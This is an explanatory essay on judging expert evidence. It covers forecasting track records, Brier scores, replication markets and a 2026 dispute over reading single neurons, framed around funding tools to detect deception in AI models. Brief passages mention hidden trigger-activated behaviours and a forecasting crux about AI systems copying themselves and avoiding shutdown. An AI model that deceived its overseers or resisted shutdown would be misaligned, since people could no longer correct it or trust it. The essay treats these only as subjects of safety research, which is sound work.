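Interested parties also influence rules by choosing which evidence officials see. US agencies usually invite public comments before they make a rule, and they have to consider them. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI to find out whether companies were swamping regulators with technical material, as other industries have been accused of doing.

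They found little sign of it. A business comment of typical length contained about four citations, while a university comment of the same length contained nearly ten. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, relied more on laws and government documents.

Commenters in every group commonly cited their own work. Of the 779 commenters, 56% did so at least once, but 38 of them made 55% of all the self-citations. These 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38% for universities. This comparison is based on only 117 business citations.

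Tran and colleagues see businesses as advocates for particular policies, but call civil society groups "honest brokers" because these groups cite many kinds of evidence. Their data cannot establish this, because the researchers did not record which policies the comments supported or how the commenters used their citations. A campaigner can cite 30 sources that all favour one side, and the websites that businesses cited may include serious technical reports. Companies can also influence officials through lobbying and testimony, so a short list of citations does not show that they have little influence.

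The study suggests a quick check for the adviser when a comment on his bill cites many references. He can count how many come from the commenter's own organisation, then look for one that reports a result the commenter would not have wanted.

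## Track records and forecasts

Credentials and interests are only indirect evidence of whether an expert tends to be right. A track record is more direct, and Goldman thinks it may be the best evidence a non-specialist can get. He argues that people who can't judge an expert's present claims can still judge many past ones, because many claims become easy for anyone to check with time. Anyone in Santa Fe, for example, can see whether an eclipse happens on the date an astronomer predicted years earlier. If the astronomer's predictions keep coming true, anyone can conclude that the astronomer knows something most people don't.

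The same is true of repairs. Few people can say what will fix a broken air conditioner, but anyone can see whether it runs after a technician has worked on it. Goldman adds that it should start working again sooner than machines left unrepaired, which amounts to a control. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right medicine out of tens of thousands. The answer to a yes-or-no question is much easier to guess.

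Goldman accepts that non-specialists only occasionally have access to experts' track records. But a few proven experts can help them identify many others, because they train other people and can vouch for colleagues.

### Scoring predictions

Careful experts give probabilities, so a record needs a way to score them. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities (p) and the outcomes (o), where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

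Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] ÷ n

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose the grant-maker's two researchers had each predicted whether a new tool would beat a linear probe on four tests:

| Did the tool win? | Enthusiast's forecast | Squared gap | Sceptic's forecast | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
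| No | 90% | 0.81 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.16 |
| No | 70% | 0.49 | 20% | 0.04 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.34** | | **0.11** |

The enthusiast's forecasts were closer on both tests that the tool won, but they were so confident on the other two that forecasting 50% on every test would have scored better overall.

The score also rewards honesty. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by forecasting 70% and 0.30 by forecasting 100%, where lower is better.

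Four predictions are too few to separate skill from luck. Suppose a type of event happens 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 50%. After four events, the better forecaster will have the worse score about 35% of the time. After 50 events, that chance falls to about 5%.

### Misleading records

Many predictions are too vague to score. "AI will soon become dangerous" has no date and no test, so no outcome could prove it wrong. Precise wording helps, but it can exclude events close to what a forecaster expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey on when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The order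 did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, so a forecaster who had expected governments to step in that summer would get no credit despite being roughly right.

Readers can also misunderstand what a question asked. The Forecasting Research Institute presented answers to one question as plain probabilities, although the question had asked for a prediction about the panel's own later judgment. Readers pointed this out in the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected its report.

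People also remember their successes better than their failures. An expert who made 40 predictions and mentions only the five that came true will seem more accurate than they are, so a non-specialist should ask for the whole list, with dates.

Forecasters can earn good scores by answering easy questions. If one forecaster gives each of 20 unlikely disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 10% chance, and none of them happens, their scores are 0.0001 and 0.01. Both are close to a perfect 0, but they are little help in deciding which forecaster was right about the danger. Conversely, a top scientist who attempts only the hardest questions can have a poor record. Scores are therefore most useful when the experts being compared have answered the same questions.

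Someone who forecasts one kind of question well may not do so for another, so an expert who is well calibrated about elections may not be well calibrated about AI. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), an analysis of about a million forecasts found that they generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

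### When everyone follows the best record

Even complete and accurate track records can mislead a community. In *Track Records*, the philosopher Alice Huang demonstrates this with a computer model in which simulated scientists estimate how often a coin lands heads, choosing among six possibilities from never to always. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates their opinion, some more accurately than others. Everyone can see how well the others have predicted the tosses so far.

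In one version of the model, the scientists rely only on their own tosses. In the other, each also considers the average opinion of the scientists with the best records. Some listen only to the top 5%, and others to as many as the top half.

Averaged over 600 runs of 100 rounds each, following the scientists with the best records made the group less accurate. It also greatly weakened the link between a scientist's accuracy and how much the others trusted that scientist. Some scientists have good records in the early rounds by luck, and their mistakes spread when others adopt their opinions.

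Longer records don't correct this, because by the time they accumulate, nearly everyone has similar opinions and therefore similar scores. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, a scientist who says 70% can expect a Brier score of 0.2100 and one who says 72% can expect 0.2104. That difference is too small to detect in a hundred tosses.

Huang tried two remedies. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists ignored each other until the 51st toss. It improved less when half of them chose at random whom to listen to, because they sometimes listened to poor forecasters. Huang acknowledges that real scientists often can't wait, since experiments are expensive and predictions are few. She also discusses a more optimistic model by Bruner and Holman, in which people slowly learn whom to trust and end up relying on the right people.

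A coin is much simpler than a scientific dispute, so the model can't show how often this happens in practice. But it somewhat resembles the early history of sparse autoencoders, when other laboratories followed Anthropic's first successes before most of the comparisons with simpler methods had been done. The model also casts some doubt on Goldman's hope that proven experts can vouch for others. An outsider should prefer predictions that experts made before they heard what the field's leaders thought.

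### How forecasts about AI have turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in subjects such as AI and climate change, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with unusually good records. By late 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports. Four of them concerned AI's performance on tests, and both groups had thought the actual results unlikely:

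| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each outcome about two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to a single test, which favours the experts by perhaps 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that would be right only if the questions were independent.

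Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but their climate forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. For example, the experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Different experts answered the AI and climate questions, but the pattern suggests that experts may have done better on AI partly because they tend to expect fast progress in their own fields.

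Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule predicting no change or a rule predicting that current trends would continue. The median forecast was much better than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. Forecasters therefore need to be compared with a baseline, just as interpretability tools do.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. So far, the panel's forecasts have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. For the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours.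 METR reported a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

Mathematics was the biggest surprise. The panel's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for solving a problem of that kind was about 2054. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

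Todd scored several groups' forecasts of AI progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Outsiders had good reason to discount the leaders' forecasts, because those leaders gain from excitement about AI, but their record on this subject was better than that of more neutral people. Todd chose which forecasts to examine and had argued in 2025 that AI might advance very quickly. He does report his own misses, though. For example, he forecast that AI would score 32% on a hard mathematics test by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

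A good record of predicting AI's abilities doesn't show that someone can predict its dangers. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on questions that had been resolved and how likely they thought various long-term catastrophes were. The adviser therefore can't settle the dispute about deception by finding out which scientist was better at predicting test scores.

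The panel has also made forecasts about danger, but few can be scored soon. In spring 2026, its median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts gave a 0.3% chance by 2030, and 2% by 2050, of a catastrophe involving AI that kills over 10% of humanity.

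The adviser could also ask an AI system for a forecast at little cost. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasters were statistically tied. But Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how well this success carries over to less traditional questions, such as what would happen if a particular law passed.

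### Predicting which findings will replicate

Researchers have also tried to predict which published findings would hold up when the study was repeated. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined four projects covering 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences. Participants, mostly academics, first gave probabilities in a survey, then traded contracts that paid out if a finding replicated. A contract's final price serves as the group's probability, so 0.7 means roughly a 70% chance.

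Market prices were on the right side of 50% for 73% of the findings, and average survey answers were for 66%. This difference could be due to chance. Both sets of forecasts were too optimistic. The average market price was 63%, but only 49% of the findings replicated.

Predictions of failure were much more informative than predictions of success. Traders expected 31 findings to fail, and only three of those replicated. About a third of the findings they expected to replicate did not. Findings that failed were therefore about nine times as likely as those that replicated to have been priced below 50%, whereas findings that replicated were only twice as likely as those that failed to have been priced above 50%. A funder should give more weight to a group of researchers' doubts about a result than to their confidence in it. Some of the failures may have been mistakes, however, because two of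 the projects used samples that could miss a real but smaller effect.

Findings with strong statistical evidence (a p-value of 0.005 or less) replicated 74% of the time, and the others 28% of the time. Predicting that only the first group would replicate would have been right about 73% of the time, about as often as the market. For a funder with no market to consult, the strength of the original evidence is a good substitute, at least in these fields.

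### Creating a record on purpose

A funder can test two opposing experts' predictions without waiting for a track record to build up. Before a study begins, both experts can write down the probability of each possible result and give their predictions to someone who will publish them after it ends. This stops either from falsely claiming to have expected the result.

The grant-maker needs to choose questions on which the experts' forecasts differ widely. If the enthusiast gives the tool an 80% chance of beating the linear probe by at least five points and the sceptic gives it 20%, either result will be four times as likely on one view as on the other. If they say 55% and 45%, the ratio is only about 1.2, and she should look for a better question before she pays for the experiment.

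Experts can look for such questions together, in what researchers call an adversarial collaboration. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report one that ran for eight weeks in 2023. Of its 22 participants, 11 were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100, and 11 were sceptical. The worried participants were all experts in the subject, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

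The two groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to the danger after GPT-4's release. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

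The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about the long-term danger. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

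Even a good crux changes forecasts little on average, because the answer that would change them most is usually the less likely one. In one of the report's illustrations, a worried person starts with an estimate of 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance that a question will be answered in a reassuring way. That answer would lower their estimate to about 6%, but the other answer would raise it only to about 30%.

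The worried group's best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems harmfully seeking power. Sceptics generally put little weight on theoretical arguments with many steps, but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. A carefully controlled experiment on scheming could therefore persuade them even though years of argument have not.

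The most important cruxes run until 2030. The AI forecasts from this period that have resolved mostly concern test scores and other abilities, which improved faster than nearly everyone expected. But the collaboration's participants had not considered progress in many of those abilities a strong crux, so by their own account it should not have changed their minds much.

The collaboration's funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), had its own view on AI risk, and its staff helped find the worried participants. Future projects could avoid this problem by having each side choose its own representatives. They could also take on narrower questions. The participants in this collaboration were arguing about the rest of the century, but a dispute about whether a deception detector works can be resolved in weeks.

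### Whose record counts in interpretability?

Hardly anyone in interpretability has a track record of the kind Goldman describes. Researchers have published many claims about what happens inside models, but few researchers stated probabilities in advance or agreed on how to score the results. Their reputations depend largely on influential papers instead.

Researchers have made a few informal predictions. Google DeepMind's researchers, for example, wrongly expected sparse autoencoders to beat the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. This counts against their judgment on that question, but they were willing to publish a failed prediction, which is a risk that researchers avoid if they say only after the result that they had always doubted the method. One failed prediction is also not much of a record, and the people who built and tested the method may still know the most about why it failed.

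Before deciding on the $20 million, the grant-maker could build a better record of the two researchers' forecasts. She could pay a third group to prepare 50 small tests on open models, each comparing the proposed tool with a linear probe. The tests should be new, since both researchers have probably seen the published results. For every test, each researcher would privately give a probability that the tool wins. The grant-maker would then score their forecasts against each other and against a simple rule, such as always using the tool's win rate in earlier comparisons as the probability.

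Fifty tests of the same tool on similar models would not be independent, so she should include several different models and kinds of deception. Even then, the winner would have shown only that they can predict how similar tools perform on similar tests. That would help with her funding decision, but a claim that the tool reveals a model's real intentions would need a different test.

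## Weighing all the evidence in one open dispute: can single neurons be read?

Interpretability researchers spent much of late 2026 arguing about whether people can understand a neural network by reading its neurons one at a time, and the dispute was still open in early December. It matters to the grant-maker because a team that could read neurons directly might not need sparse autoencoders and could look for signs of deception in the model itself.

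### The older view

For years most researchers thought reading single neurons was hopeless. In 2023 Anthropic described the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The favourite example was a neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition model, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, seemed to explain such cases. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) still gave these mixed neurons as the reason the field had turned to patterns across many neurons.

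### The challenge

In January 2026 researchers at Transluce and Stanford University questioned part of this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many units a model needs for a simple grammar task, such as following "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They picked the units that seemed to affect the choice most, held all the others at their average activity, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

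faithfulness = (preference with only the chosen units − preference with none) ÷ (preference of the whole model − preference with none)

A score of 1 means the chosen units are enough to perform the whole task. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, about 200 neurons scored close to 1, so neurons did about as well as sparse autoencoder features.

Neurons had done much worse in earlier comparisons, largely because of a poor baseline. A layer combines its neurons' activity into a new list of numbers before passing it on, and each number mixes the activity of many neurons. Earlier researchers had used these mixed numbers to represent neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activity instead, they needed about one-hundredth as many units. A better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap.

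They also traced how the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They picked out 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 influential ones. These fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states.

In October Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much broader claim in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. A neuron's activity can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts these two "poles" separately. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

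Cammarata thinks researchers, including himself, misread the early examples. He now believes the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both have. He attributes many other mixtures to a neuron's role growing in stages. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also retrained Inception v1 with a better architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

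Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. The researchers studied a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. In each layer, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%.

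Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they examined. A second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text. In another test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with a simulation based on its description. The simulation repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could in principle repair. They acknowledge that some neurons do have several unrelated functions.

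Anthropic published two posts on 23 November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Each fact was spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to it.

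The other post, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested whether neurons are useful. It found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering what a model writes.

### The replies

Specialists disagreed about Cammarata's essay as soon as it appeared. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) collects some of the reactions. One researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year, while Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand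 less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.

In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what texts Goodfire used and points out that safety researchers most need to predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes reading the prompt as a simple baseline, to check whether the explanation tells a person more about what the model will do.

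The most detailed reply was *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, published on 28 November by a group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026). Goodfire's figures for how few neurons matter came from one model, so the group ran a similar test on 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each piece of text, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss each time. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, though the smallest rise was only 1.4-fold, in a family that covered a narrow range of sizes.

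The group also found that Goodfire's figure depended on which neurons Goodfire counted. Goodfire kept 320 of 4,096 neurons, or 7.8%, but this count leaves out an always-active shared expert that Goodfire did not touch. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, or 12% if all of them were ranked together.

### Which claims did they test?

Cammarata and inneratom-ai measured different things, though a non-specialist who reads only the titles will think they contradict each other. Cammarata's 90% is about how many functions a neuron has, while inneratom-ai counted how many neurons matter at once and did not examine what any of them do. A model could need 286,000 neurons for each piece of text even if every one had a clear function. The title from inneratom-ai therefore goes further than its data, and the group plans a separate study of the 90% claim.

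As evidence for Cammarata, the grammar test has the same limitation. It shows that a few neurons can control a choice between two verbs, but those neurons might have other functions elsewhere. The Dallas example comes closer to testing whether people can read neurons, though the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense.

Much also depends on what counts as one job. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron fires on two unrelated subjects but contributes the same name each time. Many of the older studies looked at what makes neurons fire, so the older and newer findings may both be accurate. Cammarata says that his percentage shifts with such choices and asks readers to treat it as a rough indication,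 so it would be unwise to use it as a target in a grant agreement.

### Which baselines did they use?

The 95% figure comes from an easy comparison, with random text. Suppose a neuron fires on mentions of Colorado. Hardly any random passage will mention Colorado, so even the vague description "places in America" would be right most of the time. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. The 73% figure is more informative because the simulation has to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each word, but this figure applies only where the neuron fires strongly.

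After the trouble with sparse autoencoders, anyone assessing a method like this should ask how well it scores when applied to something meaningless. Tigges and colleagues include baselines that use random directions in place of neurons. The grant-maker should give more weight to how far real neurons beat those directions on the same tests than to the 95% figure.

inneratom-ai ran another control on two mixture-of-experts models, where neurons in the experts seemed unusually selective about which words they responded to. When the group sorted the text with a standard clustering method instead of the model's router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the text beforehand. The group has not yet run this control on the model that Goodfire studied, and warns that the result may differ.

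### Groups, stakes and changes of mind

Three groups have published evidence that neurons are easier to read than people thought: Goodfire, Anthropic, and Transluce with Stanford. Goodfire's essay and paper count as one group's work because Cammarata is an author of both. The Anthropic and Transluce-Stanford groups both worked with versions of Llama 3.1 8B and used automatic descriptions of its neurons that Transluce had published in 2024. Anything odd about that model or those descriptions could have misled both groups. This is less worrying because Arora and colleagues got similar results on two Gemma models, and Shone and Dunlap's main method looks at what neurons contribute, which the descriptions can miss. For example, the description of the "John" neuron does not mention John.

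Goodfire has the most obvious stake because it sells interpretability tools. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported in November that OpenAI had discussed a possible acquisition or partnership with the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Transluce has a smaller stake because it had already invested in describing neurons.

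Several of those involved are also revising earlier views. Cammarata helped find the circuit in Inception v1 that first persuaded many people of superposition, so he is criticising some of his own best-known work. This makes his sincerity easier to believe. But by his own account, his earlier misreading of a network misled the field for years, which is a good reason to have someone else check his new reading.

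Goodfire had less to lose than Anthropic by changing its mind. In July 2025, Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* introduced the company's founder as someone whose team had "successfully disentangled" superposition. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* presents a tool built on the older approach, which the company retired in February 2026. But Goodfire can sell its services whether the right unit is a feature or a neuron, as long as customers believe the network can be understood. Anthropic's posts are somewhat stronger evidence, because the company had published the best-known work on sparse autoencoders and had less to gain by making that work look unnecessary.

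Potts's criticism deserves more weight than a habitual sceptic's would. He defended the field against people who think it can't succeed in Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, and Arora and colleagues thank him for comments on a draft. He was a likely ally, but the essay still didn't persuade him. Credentials don't help decide between the sides, since both include leading researchers. Track records don't help much either, because hardly anyone made a scored prediction beforehand. The coming study of the 90% claim would be a good opportunity for both sides to record predictions.

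### Putting the evidence together

To combine this evidence, the grant-maker first needs one precise claim: most neurons in today's large language models have one main job, and a short description of that job predicts when they fire strongly. She starts at odds of 1 to 4 (20%) because most specialists held the older view. The percentages below are invented to illustrate the method, and another careful reader would choose different ones.

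| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues: a few neurons control a grammar task | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Cammarata: audits find one main job | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Tigges and colleagues: descriptions predict firing | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Shone and Dunlap: unrelated concepts rarely occur together | 75% | 25% | 3 |
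| inneratom-ai: larger models need more neurons | 60% | 75% | 0.8 |
| Potts, Hilton and Nanda are unconvinced by the essay | 60% | 80% | 0.75 |

She gives the essay a low ratio because someone with Cammarata's views and employer might well have reported such audits even if the claim were false. The ratio for Goodfire's paper would be higher if the essay had not come first. The result from inneratom-ai hardly counts against the claim, since it concerns the number of neurons rather than what they do.

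If each percentage already allows for the evidence in the rows above it, she can multiply the ratios:

2 × 1.5 × 2 × 3 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 10.8

Odds of 1 to 4 become 10.8 to 4, or about 73%.

This assumes that Anthropic's result is independent of Transluce's, given whether the claim is true or false. Suppose she decides that the shared model and descriptions are a serious problem. If the claim is false and a quirk of Llama misled Transluce, it could easily have misled Anthropic too. She therefore raises, from 25% to 50%, the chance that Anthropic would get its result if the claim were false. This lowers the result's ratio from 3 to 1.5, the product to 5.4, and her final probability to 57%. If she thought that Anthropic's result was bound to follow from Transluce's, its ratio would be 1 and she would end at 47%. One judgment about dependence can therefore move her from fairly confident to undecided.

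Some of the sceptical sources aren't independent either. The three critics all responded to the same essay, and did so before the two November papers that contain most of the data, so the table lists them as a single piece of evidence. If she had counted them as three independent pieces, each with a ratio of 0.75, her first answer would have been 60% instead of 73%.

### Readable neurons and safer systems

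The grant-maker's board needs to know whether the $20 million programme would catch deception that cheaper methods miss, and the evidence on that is weaker than the evidence on whether neurons are readable. Shone and Dunlap's comparison is the closest to the board's question, and in it neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In an earlier, similar test, sparse autoencoders did badly against a linear probe, which is also a trained classifier.

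One advantage of using neurons is that nobody has to collect labelled examples first. This could matter for detecting deception, because researchers have few examples of a model deceiving people for its own reasons, and a probe trained on staged deceptions may miss genuine ones. Shone and Dunlap also report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models, including behaviours that only a secret trigger sets off. That is closer to what a funder would want than detecting openly harmful text, though researchers had trained these behaviours into the models.

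The number of neurons is a problem even if each one is readable. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 33 days without a break to read the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one piece of text. AI agents could read them much faster, but they would still have to work out what the neurons do together. Arora and colleagues say that even their circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question.

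Suppose the grant-maker thinks that a neuron-based tool has a 30% chance of beating a linear probe at catching deception if the claim about neurons is true, and a 10% chance if it is false. (These figures are also only illustrative.) At 73% confidence in the claim, the tool's overall chance is:

(0.73 × 30%) + (0.27 × 10%) ≈ 25%

At 57% confidence it is about 21%, and at 47% about 19%. Her answer to the board barely changes, although her view of the scientific dispute has changed a lot. She would learn more from a direct comparison of the two tools than from another paper on whether neurons are readable.

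Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on breaking models down into understandable parts, but it also now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. This strengthens the case for tools that look inside models, but it doesn't favour reading neurons over using probes, since both do this.

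### Levy's objection

Neil Levy objects to this whole procedure, arguing that criteria like Goldman's only extend trust that a person already has, because applying them well takes expertise. If he is right, the grant-maker's table mostly records whom she trusted before she began.

The neuron dispute gives him some good examples. Asking about baselines would not have protected her in 2025. Researchers would have told her, truthfully, that they had compared their features with neurons, and it took specialists to notice that the comparison used the mixed output of a layer. She also can't tell whether a quirk of Llama could have affected Anthropic's method, and that judgment moved her answer by 16 points. Another poster, inneratom-ai, is unfamiliar and has no earlier posts on the forum. She takes its numbers seriously because they look like careful work, but careless or dishonest people can imitate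 that look. Someone who started out trusting Goodfire might have dismissed the same post as an attack by unknowns.

Other parts of the assessment needed no expertise. Anyone can see that Goodfire's figure came from one model, that Cammarata is an author of both the essay and the paper, and that the company sells interpretability tools. Anyone told that a model needs only 7.8% of its neurons can ask how many that is. The objection is also less damaging than it sounds, because specialists also extend trust when they rely on colleagues' data. Trust is harmful mainly when someone trusted the wrong people to begin with, and the criteria won't reveal that mistake if they are applied with those people's help.

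The best reply is that a funder or government can pay for new evidence instead of relying only on what exists. Checks in this field can be quick. The test on 23 models appeared 18 days after Goodfire's paper. To check the 90% claim, the funder could ask Cammarata and one of his critics to agree in writing on what counts as one job. A third group would then draw 200 neurons at random from models that neither of them chose, and mix them with random directions. Raters nominated by each side would judge the whole set without knowing which items were neurons, using texts that include jailbreaks and near misses. If the true share is 90%, a sample of 200 would usually give a figure within about four percentage points of it.

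Choosing the third group also takes expertise, as Levy could object, but much less than deciding who is right. Each opponent can veto a group they consider incompetent, and the grant-maker can check for herself whether both opponents signed the same plan before the results came in. She has to trust the third group to follow that plan, but she can reduce this risk by paying two groups to do the work separately.

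The reply is weaker where both sides could miss the same error. Supporters and critics of sparse autoencoders might all have approved the faulty neuron baseline in 2024, and a signed plan would only have made the result look more reliable. The reply is also of little use to ordinary citizens, who can't commission checks. For them, Levy's objection still mostly holds unless the funders and public bodies that pay for the checks publish the plans and the results, including unwelcome ones.

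## Deciding before the dispute is settled

A commissioned check can settle many disputes, but it may not be finished before the grant-maker's board meets or the adviser's committee votes. Each of them therefore has to decide how much evidence is enough.

### Why the cost of a mistake matters

Philosophers call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid weighing it. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should require much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

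Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject anything. They can report that a claim is 75% likely and leave the decision to people who know the consequences. This would suit the adviser, who does not want a scientist to decide for him how much risk the public should bear. But Rudner had already pointed out that a scientist who reports 75% has accepted that the evidence supports that figure.

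In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas found similar judgments much earlier in the research. In one of her examples, scientists gave rats dioxin, a toxic chemical, and pathologists had to decide which marks on slides of the rats' livers were tumours. Groups that examined the same slides years apart reached different counts. Counting borderline cases as tumours raises the risk of exaggerating the danger but lowers the risk of missing it.

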